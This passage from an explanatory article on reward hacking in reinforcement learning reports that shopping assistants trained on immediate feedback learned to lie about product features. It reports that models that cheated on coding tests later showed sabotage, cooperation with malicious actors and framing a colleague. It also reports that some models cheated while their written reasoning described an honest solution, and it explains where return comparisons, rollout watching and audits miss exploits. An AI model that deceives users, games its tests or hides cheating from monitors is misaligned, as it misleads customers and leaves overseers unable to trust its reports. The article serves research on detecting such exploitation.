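| Simulated outcomes, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated outcomes, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Simulating outcomes removed most of the benefit of lying, even when the weaker model ran the simulation.

Liang and colleagues then tested a similar pair of assistants on 200 people. Straight after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback assistant and 3.69 for the RLHS assistant. After participants learned whether the product met their needs, the immediate-feedback assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS assistant's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the immediate-feedback assistant and 23% for the RLHS assistant. The purchases were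 hypothetical and the assistants' replies were written in advance, but the results are still good evidence that the benefit extends beyond simulated customers.

The method requires the simulated outcome to be independent of what the assistant says. If the world model simulated the outcome as though the assistant's false claim that a television had 8K resolution were true, training would reward lying again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They argue that errors in the world model then give the assistant no incentive to distort anything.

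That is true, but the assistant still influences which product the customer buys, and so which outcome the world model has to predict. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a cheap television has 8K resolution. An assistant that steers customers towards it will get good simulated outcomes without sending the world model any text. This is an example of selection of optimistic errors. The simulated customer still receives the assistant's words, so user-simulator hacking also remains possible.

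The shopping task offers little opportunity for this kind of exploitation, because a short table of features settles the outcome. Simulating the effects of medical or financial advice would be much harder. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N steps ahead is at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This shrinks as N grows, but the formula has no term for errors in the simulated outcomes, and those errors usually grow as the simulation gets longer.

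### Whether learned exploits spread

A learned exploit would do more harm if it also changed how a model behaves elsewhere. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from coding environments with flawed tests, where a model can get full marks without solving the problem. These environments actually ran the code, so the flaw was in the tests rather than in a model of the dynamics.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent, and list sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors among the results. Either preventing the cheating or making safety training more varied removed the effect.

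Attempts to find the same effect in other models have had mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently cheated, but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In four runs where models were first given synthetic documents about the cheats, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour after training was between 6% and 13%. Much of this came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. The documents alone had raised the rate in two of the four models tested, so cheating may not explain the whole effect.

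Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B without such documents and in a wider variety of environments. The models cheated more often in some unfamiliar environments too, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. The researchers think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suggest the documents used in the earlier studies may have taught models to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with a malicious character.

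Liang and colleagues found a milder effect. They trained a model only on shopping conversations, then tested whether it could recognise made-up answers to general questions. Its accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training with immediate feedback, and 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a model exploits wrong dynamics. A model that tampers with a test has information that it is cheating, whereas the maze robot cannot tell a hole in the wall from a door. If the suggestion about character is right, exploits that look like ordinary success should be less likely to lead to wider misconduct. They could still spread as false beliefs, such as that amusing actions earn points.

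### Comparing predicted and real returns

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to run the policy in the real environment and compare its return with the simulator's prediction. *Dream-MPC* found small differences but tested only one task, and it warns that models of other environments may be less accurate. On a harder task with a running dog, a related planner overestimated future reward early in training and underestimated it at the end, so an average over all of training could hide both errors.

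The main drawback is the number of real trials needed. The best VizDoom controller's survival time had a standard deviation of 556 steps between games. Detecting a shortfall of 100 steps at two standard errors would take about (2 × 556/100)², or 124, real games. Running that many trials is easy in a video game but laborious on a robot that someone has to reset by hand.

The comparison also doesn't show which predictions were wrong. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, developed a more detailed test for video world models of Atari games. They paired each generated 60-step rollout with a real one that had the same starting point and actions. A separate program read the rewards from the images. Liu and Tang then replaced a few imagined transitions with the real ones and measured how much the error in the return fell.

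| Transitions replaced | Median share of the return error removed |
|---|---|
| Those around a reward or the end of an episode | 70% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number, with the largest pixel errors | 15% |

The error was therefore concentrated in a few important moments. Such an error can invite exploitation when the model misses a lost point, because a bad action then looks better. Missing a scored point instead makes a good action look worse. The test also requires repeating the simulated actions in the real environment from exactly the same state, which a game emulator allows but a physical robot can only approximate.

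### Trying another simulator or model

Testing an agent in a second simulator can reveal exploitation without a robot. If a simulated swimmer gains free energy from the Euler method, it should lose that advantage in an engine that updates velocity before position. Similarly, changing the language model that plays the customer can reveal user-simulator hacking.

Someone has to build the second simulator and fit it separately. Even then, an exploit will go unnoticed if both simulators leave out the same thing. For example, a jump may work in two simulators that model joints as perfectly rigid but fail on a robot whose joints flex. A lower score in the second simulator doesn't prove there is an exploit either, because the second simulator may be the one that is wrong.

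With a learned simulator, the designer can keep one or more models out of policy training and use them only to test the finished policy. This takes extra computation, and it leaves less data for the other models if the held-out model has its own share of the recordings. Models fitted to similar data may also have the same gaps. Liu and Tang found that the return errors of three published families of Atari models were concentrated around rewards and episode endings.

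However, models that make errors at the same moments can still favour different behaviour. In one Ms. Pac-Man position with eight possible plans, one model rated all the plans equally, another rated the best plan highest and the third rated a different plan highest, so comparing the models would have revealed the disagreement. A held-out model stops being an independent check if the designer keeps using it to choose between policies, because the choice will then favour policies that it overrates.

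Disagreement between critics is a warning sign that takes less compute to obtain. On the dog task, *Dream-MPC* reports rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.68 between the critics' disagreement and the size of their errors. Disagreement can therefore help in choosing which episodes to inspect, but the correlation is too weak for low disagreement to show that an episode is free of exploitation.

### Watching rollouts

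People can spot some exploits that don't show up in a score, but *RENEW* relies on people only to catch obvious violations, not to judge finer points of physics such as how a liquid flows.

Watching rollouts is slow and can miss rare behaviour. Watching 200 one-minute rollouts takes more than three hours, and if an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, there is still a 13% chance of not seeing it. The exploit becomes easier to find as training makes it more common, but by then the policy has learned it.

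The larger problem is that a false result may look normal. In Liu and Tang's experiments, the models generated the frames around rewards and episode endings slightly more accurately than other frames, with a median pixel error 0.85 times as large. A viewer who looks for blurred or distorted frames will therefore mostly check the wrong ones.

Good behaviour can be misleading too. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, a model got a high hidden score for not avoiding a tile that could shut it down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

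A model's written reasoning does not always reveal cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, led some models to cheat while their reasoning described an honest solution. Broader audits can also fail. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.
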